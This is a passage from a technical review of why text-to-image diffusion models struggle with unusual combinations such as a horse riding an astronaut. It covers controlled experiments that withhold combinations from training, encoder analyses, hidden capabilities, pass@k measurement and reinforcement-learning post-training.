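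Mirroring a photograph is an easy way to balance left and right, but it can't turn an astronaut riding a horse into a horse riding an astronaut. A developer would need new pictures showing how a horse sits on a person.

### Do these failures show a lack of composition?

Marcus argues that the horse and astronaut example shows that these models generally cannot derive the meaning of a sentence from its words and grammar. The icon experiments are good evidence against the strongest version of this claim. Networks with no built-in grammar drew every new arrangement correctly when each icon had appeared equally often in both positions in the training data, but the same design failed when the data were skewed.

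But balanced data is a demanding condition. People can draw a horse riding an astronaut without ever having seen a horse ride anything. If composition is the ability to put anything into any role, a model that must first be trained on each thing in each role lacks it. Lovering and Pavlick lean towards this view and describe Stable Diffusion's behaviour as "mix-and-match". They leave open whether "compositional" should describe what a model does or how it does it.

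Chang and colleagues also tested only positions. Moving an icon from the bottom to the top doesn't change its shape, whereas a horse has to bend its legs around the astronaut, and a cat has to put its paws on the keys. Nobody has yet shown that balancing roles in training is enough for actions like these. ReBind comes closest, since it teaches unfamiliar roles in an action.

Newer systems can sometimes draw a horse riding an astronaut. In *It's like déjà vu all over again*, Marcus got one from Google's Gemini after several rounds of prompting, in one image out of three. He reports in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 failed all four times in June 2025. By April 2026, ChatGPT Images 2.0 had drawn a horse riding an astronaut who was riding a pelican on a bicycle, in a picture posted by Willison (2026). A single picture is weak evidence of the success rate, and this example is so famous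 that developers may have trained on it. Marcus tried to avoid that problem in 2025 by asking ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey, and got a tree growing out of a monkey.

Success with other complicated prompts doesn't settle the matter either. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander claims to have won a bet that image models would manage several such prompts by June 2025. One prompt was for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. The model has to put the bell on the llama's tail, but the child riding the llama is the usual arrangement. Marcus replied in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* with further errors by GPT-4o, mainly involving parts and wholes.

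Researchers who need pictures of reversed roles still take precautions. *Seeing vs. Believing* (2026), a test of how models interpret strange scenes, used a language model to turn each reversal into a detailed description of what a viewer would see, then passed that description to Gemini. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used Gemini to make a different set of unusual images. It kept 89 percent of those with an unexpected colour, but only 51 percent of those in which an object had to face a particular way and 39 percent of those with a changed spatial relation. Some images were rejected because they were ambiguous or of poor quality, so the true failure rates are lower than the rejection rates.

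## Experiments that withhold combinations from training

To show that a model fails to draw a hacker cat because its training data lacks pictures of one, a researcher would have to train the model from scratch twice, once with such pictures and once without. Fine-tuning a finished model can't show this, because nobody knows for certain what was in its original training data.

Such a test is practical with small models. Researchers render simple images with a program, so they know exactly what each one shows. They leave out chosen combinations, train a model from scratch on the rest, and then prompt it for the held-out combinations. If the model draws every trained combination correctly but fails on the held-out ones, and succeeds once they are added to the training set, their absence caused the failure.

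Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) began this line of work on diffusion models in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, using images of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. They measured each held-out combination's distance from the training data as the number of properties in which it differed from the nearest trained combination. The models learned to draw nearby combinations before distant ones. Success with a combination is roughly the product of success with each property, so it stayed low until the model had learned every property and then rose steeply.

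### Coverage and density

Amish Sethi and colleagues at Princeton University extended the method to six properties in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*. Their framework, the Visual Generative Lab, produces 64-pixel-wide images of plain objects that vary in size, position, rotation, count, shape and colour. The model has 22 million parameters and receives the requested values as numbers or category labels instead of text. Simple programs check the results, for example by measuring a circle's area, so the scores don't depend on another AI model.

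The main experiment used the 32 possible combinations of four shapes and eight colours. Sethi and colleagues trained models on 8, 16 or 24 of these combinations, with every shape and every colour appearing at least once. They fixed the total at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images. At each total, including more combinations left fewer images of each, and the number of images per combination ranged from 1,875 down to 208.

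At each of the three image totals, accuracy on held-out combinations rose as the training set covered more combinations. Adding images without adding combinations brought no consistent gain. When trained on 24 combinations and 10,000 images, the models drew all eight held-out combinations correctly every time.

The number of colours each shape appears in during training seems to matter, as well as the share of the grid covered. The table shows accuracy on held-out combinations for models trained on about 15,000 images each.

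| Shapes | Colours | Coverage | Colours per shape in training (average) | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 8 | 25% | 2 | 38.4% |
| 8 | 8 | 25% | 2 | 42.0% |
| 4 | 16 | 25% | 4 | 59.1% |
| 8 | 16 | 25% | 4 | 100% |
| 4 | 8 | 50% | 4 | 89.6% |
| 8 | 8 | 50% | 4 | 100% |
| 4 or 8 | 8 or 16 | 50% or 75% | 6 to 12 | 100% |

The last row combines six settings. Coverage is the same in the first four rows, but models did better with 16 colours than with 8 because each shape appeared in four colours instead of two. A model trained on triangles only in red and blue can treat "red triangle" and "blue triangle" as two unrelated things. Learning triangles and colours separately is probably easier with six colours.

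There is limited evidence that the number of colours per shape is what decides accuracy, because the total number of training combinations predicts it almost as well and 12 settings are too few to tell the two apart. At low coverage, accuracy also varied by chance. In the first row, the standard deviation between three training runs on the same data was 38 percentage points, as large as the average accuracy. The choice of missing combinations mattered less in this grid. When Sethi and colleagues drew five random halves of the grid, accuracy was 100 percent four times and 87.5 percent once.

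In the invented collection of costumed animals described earlier, pirates appear as cats, dogs, parrots, octopuses and people, while nearly all hackers are people. If the result for shapes carries over, a model trained on that collection should be better at drawing a new animal as a pirate than as a hacker, and adding ten thousand more pictures of human hackers would do little to change that.

### Which properties combine easily

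Sethi and colleagues repeated the test with other pairs of properties. The table gives the percent accuracy for one property in each pair on held-out combinations, averaged over six training runs.

| Pair | Property scored | 25% coverage | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colour and position | Colour | 97.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93.2 | 98.0 | 100 |
| Position and size | Size | 46.3 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
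| Colour and count | Count | 38.2 | 37.7 | 97.4 |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9 | 54.6 | 100 |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6 | 73.8 | 100 |
| Size and shape | Size | 26.2 | 50.5 | 72.3 |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Every combination received the same number of images in this series, so higher coverage also meant more data and longer training. This makes the table weaker evidence for coverage than the experiment with a fixed total. At the lowest coverage, the models in the second row were trained on 11 of the 32 combinations and about 3,400 images, and they got both shape and colour right in most cases. In the fixed-total experiment, models trained on 8 combinations and 15,000 images were only 38 percent accurate. Adding three combinations seems to have helped more than having over four times as many images, although the two series also differed in the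 length of training and some other details.

Size and shape are hard to combine because the same "radius" gives each shape a different area, so the models have to learn the sizes of triangles separately from those of circles. Two-thirds of the size errors at the highest coverage were on triangles with a radius of 12 pixels, which the models drew about 8 percent too large.

Shape and count were the only pair for which more coverage improved neither property. At 75 percent coverage, neighbouring objects touched in 79 percent of the images and merged into a blob that matched no shape. The objects stand in a row with gaps of only 2.5 pixels, so the test partly measures whether a model can draw narrow gaps. The models drew these gaps correctly in trained combinations, so they did fail to generalize, but the result doesn't show that shape and count are hard to combine when the objects are farther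 apart.

These tests all use new pairings of familiar values, and models have more trouble with values that were not in the training data. Models trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels could draw circles with a radius of up to about 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. Models trained on images of two to seven objects produced the right number 52.5 percent of the time when asked for zero, one, eight or nine. Training on eight times as many images brought no clear improvement. A network with 14 times as many parameters did better on average with count and position, but not with size or rotation.

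Asking for an unfamiliar value of one property can also make a model less accurate on other properties it has learned. Sethi and colleagues trained one model on size, position, shape and colour. When they asked it to place objects outside the trained area, shape accuracy fell from 100 to 32 percent, though colour accuracy stayed at 100. A model that has never seen a hacker may therefore draw a worse cat when the prompt also mentions a hacker.

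### Two objects in one scene

A single shape on a plain background has nothing to relate to. Yujin Jeong and colleagues used richer scenes in *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*. Their program, MOSAIC, renders photorealistic images of spheres and cubes. They built three grids of ten rows and ten columns:

- **Colour attribution.** A sphere in one of ten colours appears with a cube in one of the same ten colours.
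- **Counting.** One to ten spheres appear, all in one of ten colours.
- **Spatial relations.** A sphere in one of ten colours lies at one of ten angles from a brown sphere.

Jeong and colleagues removed zero, one, three, five or eight diagonals from each grid. A diagonal contains one cell from every row and every column, so every concept loses the same number of combinations. Removing eight leaves each colour, count and angle in two combinations. The researchers drew extra images from the remaining cells to keep the total nearly constant. In a set of 100,000 images, removing eight diagonals increased the number of images for each remaining combination from 1,000 to about 5,000.

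Accuracy on the held-out combinations fell as more diagonals went missing, in all three grids and with 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 images. The higher density didn't make up for the lost coverage, which agrees with the results of Sethi and colleagues. The models still drew the trained colours and angles well, so the drop wasn't simply a failure to learn them. Accuracy levelled off during training, so training for longer didn't help.

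Colour attribution held up best, followed by counting and then spatial relations. With half of the combinations missing, the models confused similar colours, such as purple with red or blue, and when they got the number of spheres wrong, they were usually off by one. Their errors with angles followed no clear pattern.

Larger datasets improved accuracy on held-out combinations in all three grids, whereas Sethi and colleagues found no consistent benefit from additional images. A likely reason is that the fixed-total experiment showed a single object in the centre of the image. Two or more objects in varying positions take more examples to learn.

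A more realistic version used ten objects, including a bicycle, a dog, a laptop and a horse, and put two in each scene. The camera distance varied, and one object often hid part of the other. Accuracy fell quickly on held-out pairs. The models often drew only one object or got the second one wrong, much as large generators leave out part of a prompt.

But Jeong and colleagues always removed the first diagonal first, which consists of pairs of the same object, such as two laptops or two horses. A model might draw two laptops as one for reasons that wouldn't affect a laptop and a horse. The first drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ordinary pairs, though the later drops are more informative.

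The researchers also tested whether the encoder that turns the request into vectors was causing the drop in accuracy. They replaced it with one trained to keep the concepts apart and, in another test, with CLIP's text encoder. Both replacements raised accuracy somewhat, but it still fell as more combinations were withheld from training.

### Imbalance with enough data

A combination can be present in the training data while one of its concepts is much rarer than the other. Jeong and colleagues tested this separately, using data in which the most common value of a property appeared 7.5 times as often as the rarest. Accuracy for colour attribution and spatial relations stayed above 90 percent with as few as 2,000 images. Counting accuracy was poor with 10,000 or 50,000 images and recovered with 100,000, largely regardless of the imbalance.

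The number of objects mattered more. With 10,000 images spread evenly over the counts, a model drew one sphere correctly every time but ten spheres only 44 percent of the time. Confining the spheres to fixed sectors of the scene greatly improved counting. Adding more objects to the other two tasks also lowered accuracy, though less than for counting.

These results seem to conflict with the experiment on pianos and submarines, where balancing the two objects raised the success rate, but both can be right because the conditions differed. The piano and submarine experiment used an imbalance of 100 to 1, and it tested a pair that was missing from the fine-tuning data. Jeong and colleagues used a much milder imbalance and tested requests that the training data covered. A moderately rare concept may be easy to draw by itself once there is enough data, but still be hard to combine with a much more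 common one.

### Composition through local dependence

Models trained on the same images can differ in how well they handle new combinations, so the amount of missing data doesn't fully determine success. As an explanation, *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* proposes that a model can combine conditions in new ways if each part of its prediction depends only on the conditions relevant to that part.

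In the simple case described earlier, each condition *c*ⱼ controls its own region *M*ⱼ of the image. The probability of the whole image *x* is then a product,

*p*(*x* | *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ) = *p*(*x* outside the regions) · *p*(*x* in *M*₁ | *c*₁) · … · *p*(*x* in *M*ₖ | *c*ₖ)

A diffusion model learns the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of this probability and equals the predicted noise up to a scale factor. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Changing a pixel in *M*₁ affects only the term for *M*₁, so the correct prediction there depends only on that region and *c*₁. Bradley also proves the converse, that predictions with this local structure always correspond to such a product.

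Bradley tested the idea on CLEVR, a collection of rendered scenes with simple objects. Each model received the objects' positions as conditions and had to place more objects than it had seen together in training. All the models used the same images but different forms of position labels. The table shows the largest number of objects each model could place correctly at least some of the time.

| Position labels | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 objects | Trained on 1–5 objects |
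|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All objects, marked on a grid | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| One random object, marked on a grid | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All objects, in a list | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| One random object, on a grid, with a local network | 5 | 9 | 10 |

A model trained on images with at most three objects could place seven when the grid marked every object, but a model given the same positions as a list couldn't place more than three. Bradley then measured which labels influenced each pixel. In the successful model, the early, noisy steps depended mainly on nearby labels. In the other two models, pixels responded to distant labels or barely responded to any.

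The last row gives the strongest evidence. Bradley rebuilt one of the failing networks so that each prediction could use only nearby pixels and labels, and its limit rose from two objects to nine. The training images and labels stayed the same, so the local structure must have caused the improvement.

Local dependence may also explain why spatial relations were the hardest task in Jeong and colleagues' experiments. A network can colour a cube without any information about the sphere, but to place one sphere at a given angle from another, it needs the other's position. To draw exactly seven spheres, it needs information about all of them. In the Visual Generative Lab, by contrast, a position is a fixed point in the frame, and colour and position combined almost perfectly even at the lowest coverage.

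The words in a prompt aren't tied to particular parts of the image. Bradley tested SDXL with a prompt for a horse with a dog to its left and a cat to its right, and found that each word had about equal influence on different parts of the image. SDXL rarely put all three animals in the right place.

The theory can also apply to a model's internal features. If one set of features represents an animal and another an art style, the model could combine them freely even though both affect the same pixels. SDXL offers modest support for this. Two prompts from the same category, such as two animals, had effects on its features that were about 1.4 to 1.6 times as similar as those of prompts from different categories. But the ratio for the output pixels was 1.42, so the features were only slightly better separated. Bradley calls the evidence from SDXL suggestive and leaves open whether local mechanisms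 explain composition in real text-to-image models.

### Training objectives and incomplete labels

*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) withheld combinations from several kinds of generator during training. A diffusion model predicts continuous values, so its prediction can be nearly right. MaskGIT, the main alternative tested, fills in hidden patches by choosing from a fixed list of codes. Its training objective treats every wrong code as equally wrong, even one that produces almost the same patch as the correct code.

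Diffusion models drew the held-out combinations much better. For example, after training on faces that included no unsmiling blond men, a diffusion model produced a convincing one, while MaskGIT's version was severely distorted. To find out why, Farid and colleagues converted one design into the other step by step. Neither the way the autoencoder compressed images nor hiding parts of the image during training made much difference in the end. The largest improvement came from having the model predict continuous values instead of choosing among codes.

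They also gave MaskGIT a second objective, to predict continuous internal features of the hidden patches. This improved its results on held-out combinations but didn't fully close the gap. In tests on driving videos, they withheld two combinations of time of day and turning direction. A model with a continuous objective did 161 and 207 percent better on them than one with a discrete objective, though both models had low accuracy. The researchers speculate that continuous objectives help because they make it easier for a network to represent each property separately.

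Missing or imprecise labels can also make a model worse at combining concepts. When Farid and colleagues randomly left out each label in 10 percent of cases during training, the diffusion model failed on several unseen combinations. It also became less reliable when they replaced exact values with broad categories, such as "red" for a precise hue, and doing both had the worst effect. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) reports that dropping labels severely harmed composition with coloured shapes, while a model trained without dropping them reached 99 percent accuracy outside its training distribution.

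Large text-to-image models also learn from incomplete labels, because web captions leave out many details and developers drop some prompts at random for classifier-free guidance. Farid and colleagues suggest that large and varied data can partly make up for this, because a model can learn an unnamed property from examples in many contexts.

### When does a model fill an empty cell?

Results in these experiments ranged from perfect accuracy to near-total failure on new combinations of parts the model had seen. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie et al., 2025) offers a theory of when a model should be able to produce a new combination. For example, someone who has never seen a peacock eat rice can picture it after seeing a chicken do so. Both birds have beaks and peck at rice the same way, so only the peacock's distinctive features, such as its tail, have to be learned from pictures of peacocks.

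In their model, an image arises from layers of hidden features, and each feature *z* depends on a few others, its parents Pa(*z*). A new combination *d* is possible if, for every feature *z*, the training data contain some combination *d*′ such that

supp(Pa(*z*) | *d*) ⊆ supp(Pa(*z*) | *d*′)

Here "supp" is the set of values that the parents can take. For each feature, some training combination must cover everything the feature depends on, but different combinations can cover different features. This requirement is easier to meet when each feature has few parents.

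A red triangle is easy by this standard, since the colour feature doesn't depend on the shape. The size of a triangle depends on two inputs, so examples of circles alone aren't enough. For a hacker cat, the model would need to have learned how paws rest on a keyboard, how a hood sits on pointed ears and how a cat can sit upright at a desk. It could learn these from pictures that don't show a hacker cat. A picture of a cat in a raincoat might show how the hood sits, and one of a cat walking across a laptop might show part of how paws touch the keys. If all the keyboard users in the data are people, the model has to adapt what it learned from human hands, and the theory doesn't guarantee that this will work.

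The condition describes what a model could learn from the data, but the model may still learn something else. In the spatial grid of Jeong and colleagues, a sphere's colour doesn't affect where it belongs, so the held-out pairs seem to meet the condition as long as other colours appear at the same angle, yet the models failed on many of them. The models of Gaudi and colleagues had the same trouble with coloured digits, although a digit's shape doesn't depend on its colour. When each concept has only two partners, a network can learn each pair separately, which becomes harder as the number of partners grows.

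So the training data must include the necessary interactions somewhere and show each concept alongside enough other concepts for the model to learn it separately. The icon experiments of Chang and colleagues also fit this view, since balanced roles mattered more than coverage. Sethi and colleagues found that it mattered little which combinations were missing, but they chose them at random, which tends to spread the gaps evenly. Web data have systematic gaps, so a whole group of animals may be missing from the same set of roles.

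Even then, models sometimes succeed. Bradley reports that a text-to-image model trained on a known collection from Flickr could draw "a cow jumping over a candlestick", which was definitely absent from the collection. Pictures of horses jumping over fences might have supplied the missing interaction, though nobody has checked. This single example also doesn't show how often such prompts work.

### From small models to large ones

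Okawa and colleagues compare their small models to the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Such work can suggest hypotheses about larger systems, but they warn against applying the results directly. The experiments show that a missing combination can cause a failure by itself, but not how often this happens in a generator trained on hundreds of millions of images. The figure of six colours per shape also can't be used to estimate how many kinds of hacker such a model needs in its training data.

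Results from the small grids are probably too pessimistic in one respect, because each concept appears with few others. A shape in the Visual Generative Lab appears in at most 16 colours, while "cat" appears with thousands of other things in a web collection. If seeing a concept with many others is what allows a model to recombine it, this difference may help explain why the newer generators tested by Lei and colleagues did fairly well on rare pairs.

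In other respects, results from the grids are too optimistic, because the labels are nearly always complete and exact and most of the properties are easy to separate. In one training run per property, Sethi and colleagues replaced their numerical labels with sentences encoded by CLIP. The model still drew the trained sizes perfectly, but its accuracy on sizes between them fell from 96.8 to 13.3 percent. Text makes it harder for a network to learn how one value relates to the next.

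They also tested eight existing text-to-image models on prompts for red circles and arrows. The best, FLUX.2 klein, got the position right in 89.4 percent of images, the arrow's direction in 74.4 percent and the count in 58 percent. Three older models scored 11.1 percent on position, the score they would get by always using the same one of the nine positions. No model did better than chance on size, and circles barely grew when the prompt asked for a larger one.

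Newer models have clearly improved at position and direction, but the test can't show whether missing data caused the remaining errors. Web captions seldom say how much of the frame an object fills, so the models may have had little chance to learn to follow requests about size. Sethi and colleagues warn against comparing these scores with their own models' scores, because the value ranges and tolerances differ and the existing models weren't trained on such images.

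Jeong and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3 on 1,500 captioned images of everyday objects. Spatial relations improved steadily, but counting got worse even as the training error fell. Counting had also got worse during training in their small models when data were limited. However, they withheld no combinations in this test, and doing so would have been hard because the model's original training data might already have contained them.

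A conclusive test for large models would train two full-size generators, one on a complete web collection and the other on the same collection with every picture of some natural combination, such as dogs at computers, removed. Removing the pictures would be difficult because many of their captions wouldn't mention the dog or the computer. Jeong and colleagues consider training large models from scratch impractical, and none of these studies attempted it.

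## Combinations a model can draw but seldom does

When a prompt for a hacker cat produces only ordinary cats, the model may be unable to draw a hacker cat, or it may have the ability but the prompt doesn't elicit it. Cognitive scientists make the same distinction between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is using it in a given situation. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bilingual person who usually speaks only one language, so an ordinary conversation doesn't reveal that they know another.

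If a model fails to draw a combination but succeeds when asked in a different way, its training data contained enough to learn the combination from, even if no image showed it exactly. A developer could then change the request instead of collecting new images.

### Where a text encoder loses a combination

A text encoder is a stack of layers, each of which revises the word vectors from the layer below. Normally only the last layer's vectors go to the denoising network. In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) instead passed on the vectors from every fourth layer, so that the network drew images from what the encoder had computed up to that point. They tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 and another open generator, DeepFloyd, and had people and GPT-4V judge the images.

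In DeepFloyd, single objects appeared between layers 4 and 16 of 24, coloured objects between layers 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects between layers 20 and 24. Earlier layers often produced the right objects in the wrong relation. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 produced a cake with clouds for frosting, and only the last layer produced a cake on a cloud.

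In about 80 percent of failures on simple prompts about a coloured object or a relation between two objects, an earlier layer of the encoder produced a correct picture. The encoder had apparently built the combination and then lost it. The true share of such failures may be lower, because each prompt had five or six earlier layers that could produce a correct picture by luck.

When the last layer failed on a prompt for a rare animal or a famous person, the earlier layers had rarely succeeded either, and Toker and colleagues presume that the encoder lacks the information. A failure on a rare concept therefore looks more like a real inability than a failure on a simple combination does.

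Prompts for two things in different colours failed most often, in two ways. For "a green cat and a blue rocket", the cat and the rocket each came out correctly at some layers, but never in the same picture. For "a black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer. The researchers suspect that the phrase "black bear" is common in the training data because it names a kind of animal, and that the word "black" in the prompt therefore pulls the bear towards that colour.

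These results may not apply to newer models, in which the denoising network determines much of how the words in a prompt relate to each other. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL use an older network design, the U-Net, that depends heavily on the encoder. When Spingarn and colleagues removed everything the encoder had computed about the rest of the prompt, SDXL's images matched or beat its normal ones only 4 percent of the time, and Stable Diffusion 2.1's only 0.2 percent. For the three newer models, the figure was 65 percent or more on most tests.

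Networks that draw a combination equally well can combine the information in the prompt at different stages. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained networks from scratch to draw two objects in a given spatial relation, and all of them learned to do so nearly perfectly. With random word vectors, one part of the network's attention extracted the relation and another extracted the objects' attributes. The T5 encoder had already merged this information in its vectors, so a network using them extracted all of it from a single token.

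Finding a problem in the text vectors also doesn't mean that one can fix it there. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, compared common and rare prompts such as "a studio photo of a red pizza" and the same photo with a blue pizza. For each prompt, they tried to reconstruct the encoder's vector *h* from its vectors for the colour, the object and the rest of the sentence. The relative error of the reconstruction *ĥ* is

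*R* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖ / ‖*h*‖

A large *R* means that the separate words don't predict how the encoder represents them together. In three models, a score based on *R* perfectly separated the rare prompts from the common ones. This was a fairly easy test, since the researchers had picked the rare prompts for their rarity, and word frequency alone separated them reasonably well. But the score also predicted which rare prompts would fail.

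Wu and Summa then trained small add-ons that made the vectors of rare prompts more like those of common prompts. This didn't improve the pictures. In a comparison on six prompts, the share of the object's pixels that had the requested colour fell. Changing the attention inside the denoising network raised that share, but by only 2.7 percentage points.

### Abilities that exist before prompts reach them

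Park, Okawa and colleagues looked for hidden abilities in small models whose training data they controlled. They trained the models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles. During training they regularly saved a copy of each model and tested it in three ways:

- **Plain request.** The model received the colour and size in the same form as in training.
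- **Exaggerated request.** The researchers made the colour bluer than any in training, for example by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).
- **Internal change.** They added the component that stands for "blue" directly to the network's internal values.

No method worked before about 6,000 training steps. From then on, exaggerated requests and internal changes worked in all five runs. Plain requests began to work after about 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in others, so for some time the models had an ability that plain requests did not elicit.

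The missing part seems to be the link between the request and the concept. When the researchers put the request-processing component of a fully trained model into earlier copies of it, plain requests started to work at about the same point in training as the other methods. Classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of a prompt, also became useful only after that point. Turning up the guidance for "hacker cat" may therefore help only if the model has already learned to separate the concepts.

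The researchers found the same pattern with celebrity photographs when they withheld those of women in hats from training. After two million training steps, the model still drew mostly bareheaded women when asked for a woman in a hat, although changing the model's internals could produce the hat from about 500,000 steps onward.

Incomplete captions can also hide a model's ability to draw a combination. The researchers deleted the word "red" from some descriptions of red triangles, then asked for a blue triangle, which the models had never seen. As they deleted the word more often, the triangle turned from blue to purple and finally to red. When they deleted half of the mentions, plain requests failed in three of five runs, while exaggerated ones succeeded in all five. Similarly, if most captions of hackers don't mention that the hacker is a person, a model could learn to treat being human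 as part of the word's meaning.

These are small models with two or three concepts, and Park, Okawa and colleagues hypothesize that larger generators have hidden abilities too. Their methods are also hard to apply to a real prompt, because there is no obvious way to make "hacker" more extreme than any hacker in the training data.

### Steering without a prompt

*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* uses example pictures to find what a prompt can't reach. Given some images of the target, a program searches for a vector *v* that, when added to the text vectors *c*, minimises the average of

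‖ε − ε̂(*z*, *t*, *c* + *v*)‖²

This is the ordinary training objective, except that the network's weights stay fixed and only *v* changes. Adding *v* during generation steers the model towards the target. The study compares steering with prompting on images of two coloured shapes, one partly behind the other, and damages the training data in three ways.

One experiment made a concept scarce by training a model on images that showed squares only behind other shapes. The model therefore had to infer what a whole square in front looks like. Prompts for a red triangle behind a green square failed, but steering succeeded more than half the time.

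The study also tied two concepts together in its training data, so that the shape at the back was blue if and only if it was a circle. Prompts could not separate blue from circles, but steering did so moderately well. Adding blue shapes other than circles to the data quickly made such shapes easier to draw, and also seemed to help with circles of other colours.

Incomplete training captions did the most lasting damage. Steering still beat prompting, but average accuracy fell below 30 percent when the captions named fewer than two of the four properties (the colour and shape of each object). The models usually got the named properties right but were close to chance on the others. The effect of captions therefore goes beyond prompting, because a model may not learn to control a property separately if the captions never mention it.

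This result seems less hopeful than the one for blue triangles, which exaggerated requests could recover. But in the blue-triangle case, the word "red" was missing from only half of the relevant captions, while here a property was missing from all of them. Web captions are probably closer to the blue-triangle case for "cat" and closer to this one for things people hardly ever mention.

Steering also worked on Stable Diffusion, which drew a better beaker, a person walking left and a rainbow in shades of grey. However, the method needs pictures of the target, and a user who already has enough of them might not need the model. The need for pictures also weakens the evidence for hidden abilities, because fitting *v* to them may supply information that the model lacked.

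The same objection applies, though less strongly, to *Generating Images of Rare Concepts Using Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2024), by Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues, because they changed only the seed (the starting noise). They suspected that a model can draw a good dog from almost any noise but a rare object only from certain noise. A program adjusted the noise until the output resembled a few reference photos, typically three to five. Stable Diffusion then drew rare objects, such as pay phones and oxygen masks, much more reliably. The prompt and the weights had not changed, so the model must already have held most of what it needed.

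### Measuring rare successes with pass@k

If only some seeds work, one can find out by drawing many images. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* images generated for a prompt is correct. If each image succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a model gets "hacker cat" right 5 percent of the time. The chance that 32 images all fail is 0.95³², or about 19 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 81 percent. Someone who generates two or three images will probably conclude that the model can't draw a hacker cat, and so will about one in five people who generate 32.

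In practice *p* is unknown. If a researcher draws *n* images and finds *m* correct, an unbiased estimate for any *k* up to *n* is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *m*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct image. With two correct images out of 32, pass@1 is 6 percent and pass@8 is 44 percent.

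No number of failures can prove that *p* is zero. After 32 failures in 32 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 9 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and after 128 failures in 128 attempts it could be as high as 2.3 percent. The evidence that a model cannot draw a combination therefore always depends on how many images someone generated.

A high pass@k also helps only if a person or program picks out the correct image, and for complicated prompts even a large batch may not contain one. *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (2026) instead corrects an image step by step. Human evaluators preferred its result to the best image from a batch that used the same amount of computing in 58.7 percent of comparisons. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) turns the prompt into a checklist of objects, attributes and relations, then edits the image if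 a small part is wrong and starts afresh if the layout is wrong. This raised the score on GenEval2, a test of complex prompts, from 34 to 71 percent without any training.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning can make occasional successes routine. In Flow-GRPO, the model draws 24 images for a prompt and an automatic judge scores them. Training then makes images like the above-average ones more likely and images like the others less likely. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from its original behaviour. The training uses only the model's own images and their scores.

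Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, asked how much of this improvement the original model could have produced with more attempts. They generated 32 images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, none of which Flow-GRPO had used in training, and gave both models the same seeds. They required exact object counts, which lowered the scores to 0.51 before Flow-GRPO and 0.91 after.

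The table gives percentages for each skill. The last column shows how many images the original model must generate to have the same chance of at least one success as the trained model has with a single image.

| Skill | Correct images, before | Correct images, after | pass@32, before | pass@32, after | Images needed to match |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single object | 84 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
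| Two objects | 50 | 95 | 99 | 99 | 10 |
| Counting | 55 | 94 | 99 | 100 | 8 |
| Colours | 71 | 89 | 96 | 97 | 5 |
| Colours of two objects | 37 | 79 | 90 | 98 | 8 |
| Spatial relations | 16 | 94 | 69 | 100 | more than 128 |

On the first four skills, the original model could already draw nearly everything within 32 attempts, so training mainly made it succeed more often, which Zhang and Liu call sharpening. Letting the judge pick the best of eight images from the original model would have achieved about 90 percent of the gain on all the skills except spatial relations.

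Spatial relations improved in another way, called unlocking. The original model had failed all 32 attempts on each of 31 of the 100 prompts, including ordinary ones such as "a cup left of an umbrella". The trained model got these right 93 percent of the time, about as often as it did relation prompts that the original model had sometimes solved. On the other skills, prompts with low initial scores also tended to have low final scores.

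The original model had failed on some of the 31 prompts only by chance. When Zhang and Liu generated 128 images for each, it got 20 of the prompts right at least once. It never got the other eleven right, while the trained model drew those correctly 92 percent of the time. Arranging the objects was a bigger obstacle than drawing them. Across all 31 prompts, when the original model drew both objects, it arranged them correctly only 5 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the trained model.

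### How a prompt without successes can improve

The model can't learn to favour a correct arrangement from a group of images if none of them has one. With a success rate of *p*, all 24 images in a group fail with probability (1 − *p*)²⁴, which is 29 percent when *p* is 5 percent and 89 percent when *p* is 0.5 percent. For prompts with hardly any successes, the improvement must come mostly from elsewhere.

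Zhang and Liu propose that a model can improve on prompts it has never drawn correctly by training on other prompts, since all prompts share the same weights. Words such as "left of" seem to have little effect on the original model's images. If some prompts with these words succeed by chance, training on them can strengthen that effect, which then helps with prompts that had never succeeded. This would also explain how Black and colleagues' model could learn to draw a dolphin riding a bike without first succeeding by chance.

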